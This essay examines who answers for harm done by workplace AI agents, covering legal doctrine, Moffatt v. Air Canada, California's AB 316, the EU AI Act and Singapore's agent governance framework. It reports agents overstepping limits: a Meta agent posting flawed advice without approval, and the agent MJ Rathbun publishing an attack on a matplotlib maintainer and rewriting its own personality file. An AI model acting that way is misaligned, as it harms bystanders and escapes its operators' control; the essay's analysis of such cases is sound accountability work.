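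Meta's spokesperson emphasised only one of these, saying in the statement Landymore quotes that the incident would have been avoided "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". This is probably true, but it is equally true that the incident would have been avoided if the tool had asked before posting, which the quoted statement doesn't mention. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the exposure to "a rogue AI agent". Neither account mentions whoever decided that the tool could post without approval, and that person could do the most to prevent a repeat.

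The employee who made the change should still have to explain it. Engineers routinely test advice before applying it to systems that protect sensitive data, and this one could see from a label that the advice came from a bot. But it would be unfair for the review to look only at the employee.

### The matplotlib case

The engineer at Meta may have had no reason to expect a post. In a February 2026 case, by contrast, the operator had many chances to look at what the agent was doing and chose not to.

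Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which links to Shambaugh's own account of the same name, Willison (2026) reports that a GitHub user called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was evidently AI-generated. MJ Rathbun, the agent behind the GitHub account, responded with a link to a roughly 1,100-word blog post it had written attacking him.

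Shambaugh was not strictly a colleague of the operator, because they did not belong to the same organisation. But they were both using a shared space, and Shambaugh had not asked the agent for anything.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's follow-up, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent did report that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

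The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it went up. When the agent later reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The text file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let humans or AI bully it, along with an invitation to revise the file. The operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

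Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He notes that the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have, and that their style and punctuation differ from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, had reason to play down their own part, and has released no logs beyond what is visible on GitHub. If the operator did direct the attack, they are clearly responsible for it. The rest of this section assumes the more likely case, that the agent acted alone.

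### Answering for whatever one delegates

On one view, an operator is responsible for everything her agent does, because she chose to delegate and gets the benefit. This rule is easy to apply, gives the colleague one person to go to, and gives the operator a reason to supervise. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about how independent parts of a system cooperate, and gives the owner of an agent "the ultimate responsibility" for it.

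One objection to holding operators responsible is that an engineer who asks an agent for an analysis hasn't authorised it to post an answer publicly, just as a manager who asks an assistant to research flights hasn't authorised him to buy a ticket. Another is that operators don't always choose to have an agent. OpenAI's personal agents are on by default in its product for large organisations, so an employee may be the operator of an agent her employer chose for her.

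The view is harsh on an operator who could not have known what her agent did if "answer for" means taking the blame, but much more reasonable if it means explaining what she wanted, correcting the error and telling the people affected. She can do all of that without having done anything wrong, and she is often the only person who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. The matplotlib operator owed Shambaugh at least this much. The operator did come forward with some of the explanation, but anonymously, so Shambaugh could not hold anyone to it.

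### Responsibility according to control

Another view divides responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm, so each party answers for its own decisions. The vendor decides whether an agent posts without approval by default, an administrator can change that setting, and the operator writes the instructions.

This view works better when the operator could not have known what the agent did, because it moves most of the responsibility to the people who gave the agent its permissions. It also directs attention to things an organisation can fix. Landymore describes an example at Amazon, where faulty changes by an in-house AI coding tool caused at least two outages at the company's cloud business in 2025. In a meeting the following March, Amazon's leaders promised more oversight of how such changes go live.

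Everyone involved can blame someone else. The vendor says the customer chose the settings, the administrator says the team wanted the feature, and the operator says she never changed the permissions. Contracts can make this worse. Burgess notes that users usually accept terms that make them responsible for safe use, often with little thought and long before anything goes wrong. A colleague who finds a wrong comment on his ticket has no way to work out each party's share of the responsibility.

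Control can also shift from vendors to the operator. The matplotlib operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. That reduced what the vendors could have noticed or stopped, and it increased the operator's share of control. The operator still had that control when not using it, and could have read the drafts, required approval or shut the agent down on any of the six days after the attack.

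### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can be held responsible for some of the things that some machines do. People are normally responsible for something only if they could foresee it and had some control over it. A machine that learns while it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so blaming either would be unjust, and the machine can't take the blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that the traditional idea of responsibility does not cover them.

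Burgess argues that when an agent is assembled from several companies' software, it may be impossible to trace its decisions to any particular human.

The main objection is that people can be responsible for a kind of harm they could foresee, even if they couldn't foresee the specific event. Nobody at Google could have predicted that Team Agent would tag a vice president in engineering bugs, but anyone who lets software write to a whole organisation can predict that it will sometimes bother the wrong people.

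Still, the argument that there is a gap in responsibility has some force for an individual operator, who may deserve no blame if she took reasonable care and had no warning. But her employer knowingly accepted a certain rate of errors when it introduced the agent, so the employer is responsible. Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still have a duty to put things right.

MJ Rathbun resembles Matthias's machines more closely than most workplace agents do, because it could rewrite the file that shaped its behaviour. But Matthias's argument doesn't excuse its operator, who chose not to know what it did. If choosing not to know were an excuse, operators would be safest never reading what their agents do.

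### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people could be wrongly blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

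This idea is meant to protect an operator who could not have known what the agent did. Her name is on the message, she is easy to find, and disciplining her costs the company less than redesigning the agent. Approval prompts can make her position worse, because people who see many of them catch fewer of the dangerous ones. If a company makes her approve hundreds of actions a week, it will almost certainly have a record that she approved the one that goes wrong, whether or not she noticed the danger.

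The crumple zone idea has limits, because some people near a failure did have control. The matplotlib operator did, and so doesn't belong in a crumple zone. The Meta employee who followed the wrong advice is a mixed case, because they could have tested it but had no part in deciding to let a company tool answer questions on a company forum.

Burgess's theory can support Meta's emphasis on that employee. Under his "Downstream Principle", the final choice lies with the receiver, who can refuse what others offer. This makes some sense for advice but works badly for an agent that moves a meeting overnight or posts someone's unfinished poster, because the colleague never gets an offer to refuse. Burgess himself warns against looking for a human scapegoat, and thinks evidence of negligent policies should shift the blame towards whoever ran the system.

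### Employer liability and agency law

In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability. A claim based on an agent's message would need three steps:

1. The operator committed a legal wrong, for instance by carelessly harming someone to whom she owed a duty of care.
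2. She did so in the course of her work.
3. The employer is therefore liable, whether or not it was careless.

A vicarious liability claim may succeed at all three steps if the project manager ignored repeated signs that her agent misreads emails. If she could not have known, it fails at step 1, because she committed no wrong and the agent, which is not a legal person, can't commit one in law. The injured party would then have to show that the employer itself was careless, perhaps by letting the agent post without review. Operators will often be blameless for actions they did not see, and vicarious liability helps the injured party least in those cases.

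Agency law makes a person (the principal) answerable for what someone acting on their behalf (the agent) does with actual authority, and for what outsiders reasonably believed the agent was allowed to do. But the agent must be a person who agrees to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Software can't agree to act for anyone or owe loyalty, and it can't be sued for exceeding its authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says in a comment that a computer program cannot legally be an agent and is an instrument of the people who use it.

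Treating the agent as an instrument means that people can't avoid responsibility by blaming it, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when nine people in a channel give the agent instructions, or when it acts without any.

American law is clearer about contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. An agent that books a venue overnight may therefore commit the company to paying for it. This rule does not help a colleague whose morning the agent wasted, because the colleague has no contract to rely on.

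### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on a company's liability for its AI's statements. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the policy did not apply to completed trips, and the airline refused him a refund.

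Moffatt won because the tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. That view is hard to reconcile with Burgess's emphasis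 on the receiver.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is of limited use to colleagues. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt as a consumer. An employee who reads an agent's answer on an internal forum isn't a customer, and a court might well expect an engineer to check the answer. Moffatt also lost his own money, while an employee who follows bad advice at work usually costs the company money. The case was a small claim brought by an unrepresented applicant, and the tribunal's rulings don't bind courts. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not consider what a company must do to make such a system reasonably accurate.

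### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill AB 316 added, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell.

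Nearly everyone who might be responsible for what an agent did has developed, modified or used it. A vendor develops the agent, a company that customises it arguably modifies it, and the operator and her employer use it.

But the section doesn't make any of them liable. The person suing must still prove a legal wrong, usually under the state's general negligence rule. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), summarises that rule as responsibility for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

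These exceptions matter when an operator didn't see what her agent did. She can't defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but she can argue that no reasonable person would have expected a tool for analysing questions to post the answers. Both arguments describe the same event, so courts will have to decide how to tell the barred defence from the permitted one. She could also blame the administrator who let the tool post, and the section may therefore lead defendants to blame each other instead of the software.

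If California law applied to the matplotlib operator, "I did not instruct it to attack" would not be a sufficient defence. The operator would also find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, having told the agent not to stand down and not to ask. Shambaugh would still have to identify the operator and then prove the elements of defamation, including some fault on the operator's part.

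### Employers under the EU AI Act

According to Nannini and colleagues, how the AI Act applies to an agent depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. The Act has no separate legal category for agents. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". When an agent is used at work, the deployer is normally the employer, not the employee who typed the instruction.

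Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26 and apply only to high-risk systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties, like the duty to inform workers, will apply to workplace systems from 2 December 2027.

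Under the EU AI Act, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that posts status updates normally isn't, so its deployer has few duties beyond the transparency rules. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. An administrator who set a team agent to score colleagues' performance could bring those duties on the employer without realising it.

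Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that rewrites its own personality file without its operator knowing when the lines changed looks like a clear example.

The Act doesn't itself entitle an affected colleague to compensation.

### What is untested between colleagues

None of these laws or decisions settles what an employee can claim when a co-worker's agent harms him. Such cases might stay rare. The developers at Google who lost a morning to mistaken comments were presumably paid for that time, so their employer bore the financial loss. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and even more reluctant to award them for annoyance.

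Product liability law is unlikely to fill the gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, property damage and data loss. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work, so it does not cover a work document that an agent ruined.

A leak of personal data is the most promising basis for a claim. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge and not doing his job. An employer would find it harder to argue this if an agent leaked salaries while compiling a report its operator was supposed to produce. The colleagues would still need to show that the operator, or the company itself, had broken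 a legal duty.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation from the organisation that controls their data if a breach of the regulation causes them damage, including distress. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation can't avoid liability simply by blaming a person who was acting under its authority. Blaming an AI agent for ignoring instructions would probably fail too, but no court has yet had to decide that.

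Discipline may matter more than compensation. In the UK, a tribunal that hears an unfair dismissal claim considers whether the employer honestly believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. If an agent posts something offensive through a manager's account, the chat system's log shows only her name. It is unclear how much further the employer must investigate before treating the message as hers. In much of the United States, where employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, she may have no claim.

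### Naming an owner

Official frameworks are meant to settle who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. Singapore launched one at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is not legally binding, but a court could plausibly consider guidance of this kind when deciding whether an employer took reasonable care.

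Under IMDA's framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. IMDA also lists sending communications, which would include both the post at Meta and the attack on Shambaugh, among the irreversible actions that may need human approval.

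When a department such as Support is responsible for an agent, a colleague with a complaint still has to find someone there willing to deal with it. Making another agent responsible only postpones the problem, unless the chain of responsibility ends with a person.

IMDA's framework divides responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they can access, while product teams build, test and monitor them. Users have to follow the usage policies and report problems. The framework defines a user as anyone who uses an agent's output for the organisation's goals, so the Meta employee who followed the bad advice would count as one. A designer whose meeting was moved overnight probably wouldn't, and he doesn't clearly belong to any of the other three groups.

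The consultancy PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, makes a "use case owner" responsible for an internal system that drafts reports. The owner confirms that the system is suitable for its purpose and makes sure it has appropriate human oversight. A separate team advises on risks, another builds and monitors the software, and the people who use a draft check and approve it before using it. This division of labour is sensible, but the system only produces drafts for people who asked for them. An owner would have a much harder job with an agent that posts unprompted in a channel of 1,500 people.

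The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before agents were common in team chats. The framework recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks, and that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It does not specify who is responsible for a particular message from an agent.

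A named owner needs the power to change the agent's permissions, read its records and switch it off. Without these powers, the owner takes the blame for actions they cannot investigate or stop. The owner also needs a manageable number of agents and a successor, which Microsoft's sponsor system already provides for. IMDA recommends giving users enough information to hold the organisation accountable. For a colleague who never asked for the agent, the most useful part is the owner's name, shown in the channel or on the ticket where the agent acted.
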